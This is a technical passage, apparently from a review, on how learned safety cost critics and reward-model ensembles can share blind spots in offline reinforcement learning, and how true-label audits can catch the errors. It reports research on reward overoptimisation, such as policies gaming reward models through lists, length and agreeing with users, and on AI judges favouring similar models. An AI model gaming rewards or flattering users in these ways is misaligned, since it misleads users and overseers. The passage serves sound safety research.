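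The difficulty is meeting the budget. Suppose staff have labelled 1% of the warehouse steps, chosen at random, and every other step gets a cost of 10. A harmless step then has an average label of 9.9, and a harmless trip of 100 steps appears to have a total cost of 990. The equivalent change to rewards would do no harm, since it would shrink every reward by the same factor and leave the ranking of policies unchanged. The ranking by cost would also stay the same, but no trip would fit within a budget of 5.

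Engineers would need a milder form of pessimism. For example, they could use all the data to learn how the robot moves, but learn costs only from the labelled steps and assign a high cost to any step unlike them.

### How wrong rewards can produce good policies

UDS works with wrong labels partly because offline training can produce good policies even when the labels are wrong. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 policies, many of them on rewards that were all zero, random or the negative of the true rewards. On many datasets, these policies still did well. Some outperformed both imitation learning and the policy that produced the data, and a few outperformed policies trained on the true rewards.

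Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner in effect solves a constrained problem in which leaving the data has a cost:

$$\max_\pi\ V_{\tilde r}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_{c}(\pi)\le 0,\qquad c(s,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } (s,a) \text{ never occurs in the data}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

V is a policy's expected discounted total, and r̃ is the reward in the data, which may be wrong. The constraint makes the policy stay in situations the data covers for the whole episode, which Li and colleagues call a survival instinct. If every policy that does this also behaves well, the reward hardly matters.

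Whether this condition holds depends on how people collected the data. Expert data meet it because staying within them means acting like the expert. Data from poor policies can also meet it if bad episodes end early. For example, a hopping robot's log stops when the robot falls, so a policy can stay within the data for long only by keeping the robot upright.

The HalfCheetah datasets contain no such hint because every episode lasts 1,000 steps, and policies trained on them with wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation. Wrong rewards also produced worse policies than true rewards when the logs came from many different policies and so contained many ways to survive. CQL, which the proof does not cover, was less robust than most of the other methods.

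In the warehouse, pessimism could provide some protection that doesn't depend on the critic's labels. If hitting a glass door ends the recording, a pessimistic learner will tend to avoid the door even when the label is wrong. But if staff reset the robot and the recording continues, the collision looks like any other familiar event.

Li and colleagues also tested safety directly by removing every step with a non-zero cost from the data for a set of simulated safety tasks and running two ordinary offline methods on the rest. The results, which they call preliminary, were comparable to those of the best specialised safety method on each task, and costs were generally low except on the circle tasks. The filter used true costs, so it would have left in any unrecorded collision.

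### Wrong labels in well-covered data

Pessimism depends on how unusual an action is compared with the data, so it gives little protection against a dangerous action that appears often. Once a policy's own behaviour enters the next dataset, that action becomes more common each round.

The cost version of the CQL formula shows how this could happen. Suppose an action causes a glass-door collision with a true cost of 10, but the critic labels it 1. The action makes up 5% of the original log. In each round, the new policy takes the action twice as often as it appears in the latest data, and the policy's behaviour becomes the next dataset. The table uses an α of 0.5 and ignores bootstrapping bias.

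| Round | Share in latest data | Share in new policy | Estimated cost, compared with latest data | Estimated cost, compared with original log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 10% | 20% | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 20% | 40% | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 40% | 80% | 1.5 | 8.5 |

When the critic compares the policy with the latest data, the penalty is always 0.5 and the action never appears to exceed the budget. The action's share grows 16-fold in four rounds. When the critic compares the policy with the original log instead, the penalty grows, and the estimate reaches 5 when the action's share is 45%. Pessimism then stops the share from growing, but only after collisions have become nine times as common. With an α of 2, the share would stop growing at 15%.

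Pessimism can limit amplification if the comparison stays fixed, much as restarting from the original model limited the growth of traits in language models. Pessimism doesn't correct the label in either case. If the action had made up half of the original log, a policy that always took it would have an estimated cost of only 1.5.

### When caution goes too far

Raising α gives more protection, and a higher setting partly fixed QDT's failure on Walker2D, but it also penalises rare good actions. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that CQL's scores on two robots fell as the share of random data grew. The formula may explain the drop. A policy that always takes a good action incurs a penalty of 9α if that action makes up 10% of the log, and 99α if more random data reduce its share to 1%.

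This could be dangerous with a cost critic, because emergency actions are rare. If the warehouse robot braked hard in only 1% of logged approaches, the formula would assign hard braking a very high cost, even where it prevents a collision.

Tao and colleagues measured the trade-off by varying the threshold at which FASP labels an action unsafe. With a lower threshold, it responds to violations further in the future.

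| Steps ahead | Navigation reward | Navigation cost | Ant robot reward | Ant robot cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 4.50 | 1.21 | 2.66 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 1.13 | 0.89 | 1.22 |
| 14 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.07 |
| 24 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| 32 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Looking 14 steps ahead kept both robots within the limit with little loss of reward. At 32 steps, the ant robot was perfectly safe but received no reward. As with QDT, finding the best setting required a simulator.

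### Logs without violations

A log may contain no violations because careful operators prevented them. If someone stops the warehouse robot whenever it gets too close to a glass door, a cost critic rates the last recorded state as harmless, even when the robot was moving too fast to stop by itself.

In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline with Limited Violation Data*, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested existing methods on 17 simulated tasks after removing all the unsafe data. CCAC, which uses conservative cost estimates, did worst, with an average cost of 12.55 times the limit. Much of this came from one task, where its cost was 97 times the limit, but its average over the other 16 was still 7.3 times the limit. Plain imitation averaged 4.44 times the limit over all 17 tasks.

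Their own method, PROCO, brings in knowledge from outside the log.

1. A language model receives a written description of the task and its safety rule. It writes a cost function that is deliberately stricter than the rule, so that states close to a violation also count as unsafe.
2. The system checks this function on up to 100 unsafe examples, all of which it should flag, and on the safe log, where it should flag only a moderate share. If the function fails, the language model tries again.
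3. Several models of the robot's movement, learned from the log, simulate what could happen after each logged state. The system keeps the simulated runs that contain a violation and also relabels the log with the new cost function.
4. A safety critic learns from both, and an existing offline method uses it to train the policy.

For simulated steps, the critic learns towards

$$y_h=(1-\gamma)\,h(s)+\gamma\max\big(h(s),\,w\big),\qquad w=\max_{z\in N}\ \min_{b}\ Q_h(z,b)$$

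where h(s) is positive if the cost function flags the state, and zero or negative otherwise. N is the set of next states z that the movement models predict, b is the robot's next action, and Q_h is the critic's own estimate. The critic assumes the worst of these predictions, followed by the robot's best response. A positive value therefore warns that a violation is coming even if the robot does its best.

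Xue and colleagues added PROCO to three existing methods.

| Method | Cost alone | Cost with PROCO | Reward alone | Reward with PROCO | Safe tasks alone | Safe tasks with PROCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 10.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0 | 15 |
| CAPS | 4.96 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 1 | 12 |
| LSPC | 6.99 | 1.44 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 2 | 8 |

The safety gains were large, but the policies lost half or more of their reward, and some barely performed the task. Relabelling the log without the simulated futures made safety much worse. The strictness of the cost function and the check against real examples also mattered.

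These failures on safe-only data seem to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that ordinary offline methods are safe when trained on safe data. The algorithms may explain the difference, since Li and colleagues used two methods with proven long-term pessimism about leaving the data, and Xue and colleagues tested neither. A conservative cost critic may still let the policy drift away from the logged data if every cost it has learned from is zero.

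PROCO's cost function is also a critic that relabels data, so it can have its own blind spots. These blind spots should differ from those of a critic trained on the log, because the function comes from a written rule. A rule against touching any fixed object would cover glass doors, provided the recorded state includes where the doors are and whether they are closed. But if the rule mentioned only shelves and pallets, and none of the 100 unsafe examples involved glass, the function could pass every check and still give a glass-door collision a cost of 0.

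## Can an ensemble detect the critic's blind spots?

The pessimistic methods above mostly judge an estimate by how unusual the action is. With an ensemble, engineers instead train several critics separately and treat disagreement among them as a sign that the estimates are unreliable. Disagreement can reveal errors that differ from critic to critic, but not a blind spot that every critic shares. LEASE's filter has the same limitation.

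### Turning disagreement into a safety margin

DRCORL, the offline safe-learning method of Guo and colleagues, calculates a cautious cost estimate from an ensemble:

$$Q_{\text{cautious}}(s,a)=\bar Q(s,a)+k\cdot \text{Std}_i\big(Q_i(s,a)\big)$$

Q̄ is the average of the critics' estimates, Std is their standard deviation, and k sets the size of the margin. Guo and colleagues use four critics and k = 2.

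Suppose five warehouse critics have no training examples of glass-door collisions. They extrapolate differently and estimate the cost at 1, 3, 4, 6 and 9. The average is 4.6, which is within the budget of 5, but the spread is about 3.0. Adding twice the spread (k = 2) gives a cautious estimate of 10.7, well over the budget.

Suppose an older critic has relabelled the log and given every glass-door collision a cost of 1. Five new critics trained on those labels might estimate 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.1. The spread is only 0.1, so the cautious estimate is 1.2. The disagreement among the first five critics revealed a gap in the data, and relabelling has hidden it.

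DRCORL averages its cautious estimate over many states and compares the average with the budget. Training optimizes for higher reward when the average is well below the budget, for lower cost when it is well above, and for a balance of the two in between. In the earlier comparison, DRCORL kept all four simulated robots within the cost limit of 1, with a highest cost of 0.89 and rewards from 0.68 to 0.88.

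It isn't clear how much the ensemble contributed to this. DRCORL also keeps the policy close to a learned model of the logged behaviour and trains the cost critics to give high estimates for the policy's actions. Guo and colleagues varied the cost limit and how closely the policy had to follow the log, but they did not report tests that changed k or the number of critics.

Averaging over states could also hide a rare danger. If the critics disagree on only 1% of states, with a spread of 5 on those states, the margin adds 0.1 to the average.

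### Why shared errors stay hidden

Suppose n critics have errors that average zero, each with a standard deviation of σ, and that any two critics' errors have a correlation of ρ. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they are identical. Then

$$\text{typical error of the average}=\sigma\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}},\qquad \text{typical spread}\approx\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

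An error shared by all the critics shifts every estimate equally, so it changes the average but not the spread. The table uses five critics, a σ of 2 and a margin of two spreads. The last column assumes normally distributed errors.

| Correlation | Typical error of the average | Typical spread | Margin | Chance that the cautious estimate is too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 2.00 | 4.0 | 0.6% |
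| 0.5 | 1.55 | 1.41 | 2.8 | 7% |
| 0.9 | 1.92 | 0.63 | 1.3 | 27% |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

Suppose the correlation is 0.9, the true cost-to-go is 5.5, and the ensemble's average is too low by 1.9, which is a typical error. The average is then 3.6, and adding the margin raises it to 4.9, which still appears to be within the budget of 5.

Training more critics hardly helps, since even an unlimited number would reduce the average's typical error only from 1.92 to 1.90. A larger k would help, but the right value depends on the correlation. A margin of two spreads is more than four times the typical error when the errors are unrelated, but only two-thirds of the typical error when the correlation is 0.9. Engineers can't work out the correlation from the spread alone, because critics that agree may be accurate or may share an error. They would need to compare the estimates with true labels.

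A policy that selects actions with low cautious estimates will tend to choose the ones that every critic underestimates, because the margin does little to correct those estimates.

### Why each critic needs its own targets

Bootstrapping can also make an ensemble less cautious than it appears. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) compared two ways to train an ensemble of reward critics, where a cautious estimate is the critics' average minus their spread.

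- *Independent targets.* Each critic learns from its own prediction for the next step, towards r + γQᵢ(s′, π(s′)). The method subtracts the spread only when it uses the ensemble to train the policy.
- *Shared targets.* The method subtracts the spread from the average at the next step and trains every critic towards the same result.

Published methods commonly use shared targets. These are the closest studied case to an ensemble that relabels its own training data, because every critic learns from the same set of cautious labels.

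Subtracting a penalty at every step sounds safer, but Ghasemipour and colleagues proved that it can raise the final estimates. For very wide neural networks, the penalties after many updates are approximately

$$\text{independent: }\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(B\,d_i)^2\big]},\qquad \text{shared: }B\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[d_i^2\big]}$$

Here dᵢ lists the differences that critic i's random starting weights cause at each logged step. The matrix B describes how bootstrapping carries changes from one step's target to the estimates at other steps. With independent targets, the penalty can't be negative because the squaring comes after B is applied. When the critics share targets, the differences are squared before B is applied, so negative entries in B can turn the penalty into a bonus.

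Lowering reward targets can raise a critic's estimate for an action outside the log. Suppose a critic fits a straight line to logged driving at 1 and 2 metres per second, and the policy is considering 3. The critic's estimate at 3 is twice the target at 2, minus the target at 1. If caution lowers the target at 1 metre per second by 2 and the target at 2 metres per second by 0.5, the estimate at 3 rises by 1.

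The signs reverse for costs. Raising the two cost targets by 2 and 0.5 would lower the estimated cost of driving at 3 metres per second by 1. Fast driving would look safer because the targets for slow driving had become more cautious.

Ghasemipour and colleagues simulated 1,000 small random problems, excluding any in which training could diverge. In 221 of them, shared targets produced a bonus for at least one action. They then tested MSG, their method with independent targets, on mazes that a simulated four-legged robot had to cross. On the two versions of the largest maze, MSG with 64 critics scored 72.6 and 71.4, compared with 39.6 and 47.5 for the best earlier method they list. The versions with shared targets failed completely on the harder mazes, although their code differed from MSG's by only two lines.

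On simpler robot tasks, four critics trained on a shared target, the average of their estimates minus the spread, did worse than a single critic. All these tests measured reward, so they don't show how often the same design would underestimate costs.

Independent targets preserve disagreement between critics, but they can't create it where the data give the critics no reason to disagree. MSG sometimes needed an extra penalty like CQL's, for example when the log contained only expert behaviour. Ghasemipour and colleagues think this is because an ensemble can't judge poor actions accurately without examples of them. Logs from careful warehouse drivers also lack such examples.

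Their results also suggest that an ensemble that relabels a log should keep separate labels for each critic, so that averaging doesn't erase the disagreement before the next round. They did not test this rule.

### Early results with reward models

An early study of ensembles in language-model training, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), found large gains. Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained five small reward models on the same comparisons and treated a much larger model's scores as the truth. The five differed only in the random starting weights of their final layer and the order of their training data.

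The researchers combined the five scores by taking the average, taking the lowest, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average. They used the combined score to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers to each prompt. All three methods improved the final true score by up to about 30% compared with a single reward model. When the researchers mislabelled 25% of the comparisons to imitate disagreement between people, the gain rose to about 75%. The average still led to overoptimisation with these noisy labels, but the two more cautious methods did not.

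When Coste and colleagues trained the policy by reinforcement learning instead, the cautious methods reduced overoptimisation, but prevented it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original policy. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, and performance suffered.

Random labelling mistakes are a favourable test for an ensemble because they don't all push the reward models towards the same kind of answer. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) looked for errors that ensembles do not remove. They note that Gleave and Irving (2022) reported negative results with reward ensembles and suspected the cause was that all the members shared a single pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore pretrained a language model five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which determined the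 starting weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times per task as a reward model, giving 25 reward models per task and size.

All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons. But their scores often differed on the outputs that training or selection favoured, especially if the models came from different pretraining runs. In one test, reward models chose the best of several summaries, and a larger reward model compared the chosen summaries with the original policy's.

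| Reward model | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% |
| Five models with different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Five models with different pretraining seeds | 90.0% |

Even the more varied ensemble had blind spots. After training on its scores, an assistant wrote about half of its answers as lists, compared with roughly 8% of answers in the human comparisons. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original text. In another task, which rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. The individual reward models led to the same habits, although the tendency to write lists was weaker with some of them.

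On the accuracy task, ensembles gave only small gains, and using different pretraining seeds made little difference. A summary with fewer details has fewer chances to be wrong, so every reward model could favour summaries that leave details out. An ensemble of safety critics could share a blind spot in the same way.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad outputs but underestimate it for outputs far from the training data. Training moves the policy toward such outputs, where all the reward models may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. The larger reward model used for testing had a related problem because it had learned from the same comparisons. A separate language model that had not trained on those comparisons found more cases where continued training made the outputs worse.

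### Biases in newer reward models

Better reward models have not removed the problem. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one at the top of a widely used leaderboard. Three of the five belonged to the same family, which limited the variety of the sample.

All five models were biased by answer length, but in different directions. An older model favoured long answers, while several newer ones penalised them, probably because their developers had tried to remove a preference for length. An ensemble could detect this bias because its members would score long answers differently.

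All five models shared other biases. They preferred a direct wrong answer to the same answer introduced with "I'm not entirely sure", and they tended to agree with users. Fein and colleagues selected questions that each model could answer correctly, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. Depending on the model, the wrong answer was favoured between 24% and 63% of the time. The spread would give some warning, because the models differed in how strongly they agreed with users, but the average would still be wrong.

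The researchers reduced biases about length, expressions of uncertainty and the position of an answer without retraining. They compared a model's internal activations on pairs of examples, such as short and long versions of the same answer, to find a direction associated with each bias, then removed that direction. Average accuracy on a general test was 70.1% before the removal and between 69.3% and 70.1% after.

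The same technique didn't work well for reducing agreement with users' wrong suggestions, because it also reduced agreement with correct ones or caused other problems. The technique also requires somebody to identify the bias first and write examples of it. Engineers who already suspected a problem with glass doors could try it, but it would not alert them to the problem.

### Models from different companies make similar mistakes

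A natural next step is to build an ensemble from different companies' models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models' errors differ, using the answers of 71 language models on one multiple-choice leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models on the first leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. On the second, the figures were 42% and 13%.

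On the second leaderboard, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often, after accounting for other factors. Sharing a base architecture added about 8 points. Using a model from a different company should therefore help, but only modestly. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

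Kim and colleagues also used some of the models to judge the others. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same answer. In a relabelling pipeline, a new judge could likewise confirm an old critic's wrong labels if it makes the same mistakes.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) likewise found that mistakes become more similar as models improve. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. Across 12 pairs of models, a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels gained more on tasks where the two were less alike. This is evidence for choosing a labeller that differs from the model being trained, though not specifically for reducing safety errors.

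In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had three models from different companies, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. At that correlation, the cautious estimate in the five-critic example would be too low about 17% of the time.

This figure probably overstates how much the models' flaws overlap. When an event is surprising, every forecaster will be wrong in the same direction, even if they reached their estimates independently. The correlation between safety critics could be higher, because critics trained on one warehouse log may share far more of their data, or lower, because the outcomes they predict may be less random.

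### Which differences help, and what they cost

The ensemble experiments best support using different pretraining seeds and independent bootstrapped targets. Different fine-tuning seeds also help, but less. Pretraining several models takes a lot of compute, although Eisenstein and colleagues released their 15 pretrained models for others to reuse. Splitting the data is another way to create variety, but Coste and colleagues gave every reward model all the comparisons because training on less data made the individual models less accurate.

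Running the ensemble takes extra computing too. In Ghasemipour and colleagues' tests, each training step took about 1.6 times as long with four separate critics as with one, and about nine times as long with 64. Going from four critics to 64 made no noticeable difference on the simpler robot tasks, but raised the scores on the two largest mazes from 46.8 to 72.6 and from 58.2 to 71.4. Ensembles that shared most of one network needed less computing but were unreliable on the mazes.

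For language models, in *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) found that an ensemble of four reward models took about four hours to train, compared with one hour for a single model. The ensemble also took about four times as long to score an answer. Their alternative trains several specialised parts inside one model and then merges them. This takes about two hours, and the merged model scores answers as quickly as an ordinary reward model. In one comparison, a policy trained with the merged model won 22.0% of the time against a policy trained with the averaged ensemble, lost 17.6% and otherwise tied. But the merged model gives only one score, so it can't provide a warning through disagreement between scores.

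These ensemble experiments did not test members trained on different people's labels or on different kinds of evidence. Either could reveal a blind spot that changing the random seed would not. For example, if glass doors are hard to see on camera, a critic that learns from sound might still recognise an impact. But if engineers trained the sound critic on labels from the old camera critic, it would learn to give the noise of breaking glass a cost of 1.

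## How many true labels are needed, and where should they go?

Critics that all make the same mistake won't disagree about it, so finding it takes labels from another source. True labels are expensive, and engineers at a warehouse that logs a million trips can check only a small share of those trips. They can use the resulting labels to fit a critic's estimates to known outcomes, or hold them back to test the labels the critic has produced.

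### Spreading a stop signal over earlier steps

In *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues use logs in which a person or an automatic monitor halted each episode at its first violation. The last step of a halted episode has a cost of 1, and every other step has a cost of 0. Almost all the labels used to train a cost critic are therefore 0, even those for steps just before a violation.

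Their method, Redistribution-based Cost Inference (RCI), fills in the earlier steps.

1. A sequence model, which is a neural network that reads an episode step by step, learns to predict the episode's total cost from what has happened so far.
2. Each step's new cost is the change in that prediction. If the prediction jumps when the robot speeds up, that step gets a high cost.
3. The last step also gets a correction, equal to the true total minus the model's final prediction.
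4. A standard offline learner, BCQ with a Lagrange multiplier, trains on the new costs.

In symbols, the cost of step t is

$$\tilde c_t=\hat C_t-\hat C_{t-1}+\delta_t,\qquad \delta_T=C-\hat C_T,\qquad \delta_t=0 \text{ for } t<T$$

where Ĉ is the prediction after each step (0 before the first), C is the true total and T is the last step. Adding up the step costs cancels every prediction and leaves exactly C.

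The table applies this to a warehouse trip that ends in a glass-door collision with a cost of 10. It compares two invented models, one that predicts the danger in advance and one that misses danger from glass.

| Step | Prediction, good model | New cost, good model | Prediction, blind model | New cost, blind model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
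| 4 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 (collision) | 10 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Total | | 10 | | 10 |

The blind model gives almost no early warning, but the trip still has its full cost of 10. Always keeping the lower of two cost estimates could have reduced that cost to 2.

Gelo and colleagues prove that RCI leaves the set of safe policies unchanged. If every trajectory keeps its total cost, every policy keeps its expected total cost, so the same policies stay within the budget and the same one is best. The proof doesn't depend on the sequence model's accuracy.

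In practice, the correction applies only to logged episodes, because it needs each episode's true total. Nobody has judged the trips that a new policy would take, so the cost critic still has to extrapolate to them. The correction also makes predictions match the recorded total even when that total is wrong. If nobody recorded an impact, the recorded total is 0, and a model that correctly predicted 9 gets a correction of −9.

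Discounting also weakens the result, because the proof sums the redistributed costs without discounting them. Suppose the model wrongly adds a cost of 8 at the start of a safe 100-step trip. The correction subtracts 8 at the end, but a discount factor of 0.99 reduces that to about 3. The critic's estimate for the trip is then just over 5, which exceeds the budget.

### How well RCI worked

Gelo and colleagues tested RCI on simulated highway driving and on a robot arm that had to avoid a spherical hazard. For each task, policies that ignored safety generated 5,000 episodes. RCI cut violation rates roughly fivefold with no statistically significant loss of reward. With only a handful of training runs, however, a small loss could easily go undetected. RCI also had fewer violations than the same learner trained on the raw stop signals or on the output of a classifier that flagged risky steps.

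For each method, the researchers tried five budgets, trained three policies per setting and evaluated the one with the fewest violations. An engineer with only a log couldn't choose a policy this way.

The driving experiments also tested faulty labels. In one test, the researchers moved each stop signal by up to 15 steps in either direction. In another, they flipped the safety labels of a random 20% of episodes. Violations rose less with RCI than with the other two methods. Both tests used random errors, so they provide little evidence about a monitor that misses every glass-door impact.

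According to the paper, the method has three limits. Logs with few safe episodes can make the policy too cautious or give it too little to learn from. The sequence model finds steps that tend to precede violations, whether or not they cause them. In the warehouse, it might therefore assign the cost to entering the glass-door aisle instead of to failing to brake. The method also currently handles only one yes-or-no safety rule.

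### Asking for labels during training

RCI can't ask for more labels once training starts. Low and Kumar (2025), in *TRACES*, describe a method, TraCeS, that does. It assumes that people can say whether an episode was safe but can't write down the costs or the budget. Its safety model gives each step a score between 0 and 1, and multiplies the scores to estimate the probability that the whole episode was safe:

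$$P(\text{safe})=\prod_t p_t$$

If an episode has one step scored 0.5, one scored 0.2 and the rest scored 1, its probability of being safe is 10%. No score can exceed 1, so good driving later in the episode can't cancel an earlier violation.

TraCeS first trains its model on an existing dataset. As the policy changes, it retrains the model on a mix of new and old labels so that the model retains what it learned earlier. To save labels, it collects them only for episodes where the model's uncertainty is large relative to its estimate.

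Low and Kumar tested TraCeS on 12 simulated tasks with a budget of 25 that was hidden from the model. The average true cost was within budget on every task, ranging from 11.3 to 24.7. TraCeS used about 2,600 to 8,800 labelled trajectories per task, and labelling every trajectory gave no clear improvement. A simpler model that estimated the costs and budget directly went over 25 on seven of the 12 tasks, usually with more labels.

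Like a confidence filter, this way of choosing episodes misses confident mistakes, so TraCeS won't request labels for glass-door trips that its model rates as safe with high confidence. Engineers could guard against this by choosing some episodes at random, but the paper does not test that. TraCeS also learns by acting, so outside a simulator the robot would commit some of the violations that people then label.

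### Learning from a few bad trajectories

*SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) uses far fewer labels. Like their OSIL method, it starts with 50 trajectories known to be bad. It adds 200 unlabelled ones and trains a cost model on pairs of groups, called bags, with K bad trajectories in one bag and K unlabelled ones in the other. The model learns to give the bad bag a higher average cost. The policy then imitates the unlabelled trajectories, with more weight on those to which the model assigns a low cost.

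Bags help because a single unlabelled trajectory may itself be bad. If a share α of the unlabelled data is good, the chance that a bag contains at least one good trajectory is

$$1-(1-\alpha)^K$$

With an α of 10%, this is 10% for a bag of one and 99.9% for a bag of 64. The argument assumes that all bad trajectories have similar costs.

Across six simulated tasks, SafeMIL's median safety result was 3.7 times better than the best competing method's. It was clearly safer on the three speed-limit tasks and one navigation task. It was only competitive on the other two, and an older method was safer on one of them.

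The choice of those 50 trajectories matters a great deal. Training raises the estimated cost of behaviour typical of the bad set and lowers the estimated cost of behaviour typical of the unlabelled set. If glass-door collisions occur only in the unlabelled set, training tends to lower their estimated cost too. Adding a few of them to the bad set would probably help more than adding another 50 shelf collisions.

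Engineers also can't check SafeMIL's costs directly against a budget, because those costs come from comparisons. The table compares the number of labels in these studies with the 200 verdicts Haroon and Fleming used.

| Method | True labels | When people provide them |
|---|---|---|
| RCI | A verdict on each of 5,000 episodes, with a stopping point if unsafe | Before training |
| TraCeS | About 2,600 to 8,800 verdicts per task | During training |
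| SafeMIL | 50 bad trajectories | Before training |
| Haroon and Fleming | 200 verdicts, plus 1,000 comparisons of clips | The verdicts come after the critic has scored the data |

### Checking the labels that a critic changed

An audit needs true labels because a critic cannot verify its own, and a second critic trained on those labels will probably repeat the same mistakes. Most of the true labels are best used on episodes that the critic changed from unsafe to safe, since a wrong change there trains the next policy to copy dangerous behavior, while a wrong change from safe to unsafe only wastes a good episode.

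Suppose a critic changes 10,000 episodes from "over budget" to "within budget". Staff check n of them at random and find no errors. If a share p of the changes were wrong, the chance of this clean result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce it at least 5% of the time is

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

| Checks with no error found | Highest plausible error rate | Hidden collisions among 10,000 changes |
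|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 295 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 99 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

So 300 clean checks sound reassuring but still leave room for about 100 collisions labelled as safe driving. Bringing the limit down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks. (An exact calculation for a pool of 10,000 allows about 2,400, because the sample covers so much of the pool.)

The table also assumes that staff notice every collision they review. If they notice only one in five, 300 checks that find no collisions are still consistent with an error rate of 5%, or 500 hidden collisions.

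Spreading the same checks over the whole log would be much less effective. Suppose the log has a million episodes and 100 of the 10,000 changes are wrong. A random sample of 300 changed episodes has a 95% chance of including at least one of those mistakes, compared with 3% for a random sample of 300 from the full log.

Some checks should go to safe labels that the critic left unchanged, especially in unusual situations, because these can also be wrong. If nobody recorded an impact, the episode was labeled safe from the start and the critic had nothing to change. A critic with a blind spot makes the same error every time, so one carefully reviewed collision with a glass door is enough to reveal it, provided someone thinks to check the aisle where it happened. Random checks can find dangers that nobody has thought of.

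A clean audit applies only to the set of labels the sample came from. If the critic relabels the data in the next round, staff need a new sample, but labels kept from a fixed checkpoint need only one audit. Finding errors is also not enough to shrink a bias that grows each round. That depends on the share of fresh labels that go back into training.

### A test that can refuse

Haroon and Fleming turn this kind of audit into a formal test. Their critic ranks all trajectories by how safe they look, and the policy imitates those above a cut-off. The test determines how low the cut-off can go while keeping the share of unsafe trajectories at or below a limit α, usually 25%.

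It starts with the top 15% of trajectories. If N trajectories are above the cut-off and staff have checked m of them and found k unsafe, the test calculates

$$p=F_{\text{hyp}}\big(k;\,N,\,\lfloor\alpha N\rfloor+1,\,m\big)$$

Here p is the chance of finding k or fewer unsafe trajectories if their true share were just above α. If p is 10% or less, the cut-off passes and the test moves to a lower one. The test stops at the first failure and returns the last cut-off that passed. If even the top 15% fails, it certifies nothing.

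About 30 of the 200 random verdicts fall in the top 15%. If the limit is 25% unsafe, the selection passes the test when no more than about 4 of those 30 are unsafe. The chance of certifying a selection that is over the limit is at most 10%, however poor the critic is. In repeated simulations with fresh samples, the rate of such errors never exceeded 7.8%.

The test certified a selection on only four of 15 tasks at the 25% limit, almost never at 10%, and never at 5%, because even 30 clean checks cannot rule out an unsafe share of about 7% at this confidence level. More labels help only if the unsafe share among the critic's top-ranked trajectories is below the limit. On one navigation task, 200 labels led to a certificate about two-thirds of the time, and raising this to 90% would take about 360.

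When a test rarely passes, the certificate it gives deserves little trust. On the Ant task, the test passed in under 1% of the simulated samples, and every pass was wrong. An engineer who keeps drawing new samples until one passes would end up with this kind of certificate.

Haroon and Fleming also tested whether the 200 verdicts would be more useful as training data. A classifier trained only on those verdicts produced safe policies on 11 tasks. Their own method, which learned from comparisons and held the verdicts back from training, did so on 12. Replacing the yes-or-no verdicts with exact costs did not improve the classifier.

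### Clean data can still produce an unsafe policy

The certificate applies only to the training data, and a policy trained on safe data can still exceed the cost budget. On the Swimmer task, only 14.5% of the selected trajectories were unsafe, but the trained policy's average cost was 58.9 against a budget of 20. Even imitating only trajectories that were truly within budget produced unsafe policies on three of 20 tasks. Some true labels are therefore needed to check the finished policy.

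The gap between predicted and actual cost can be large in constrained decision transformers, where operators request a total reward and cost. In *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025) requested a cost of 20 on nine tasks, and the actual average ranged from about 0.2 to 44.6. Two tasks exceeded the requested cost, and five used less than 40% of it.

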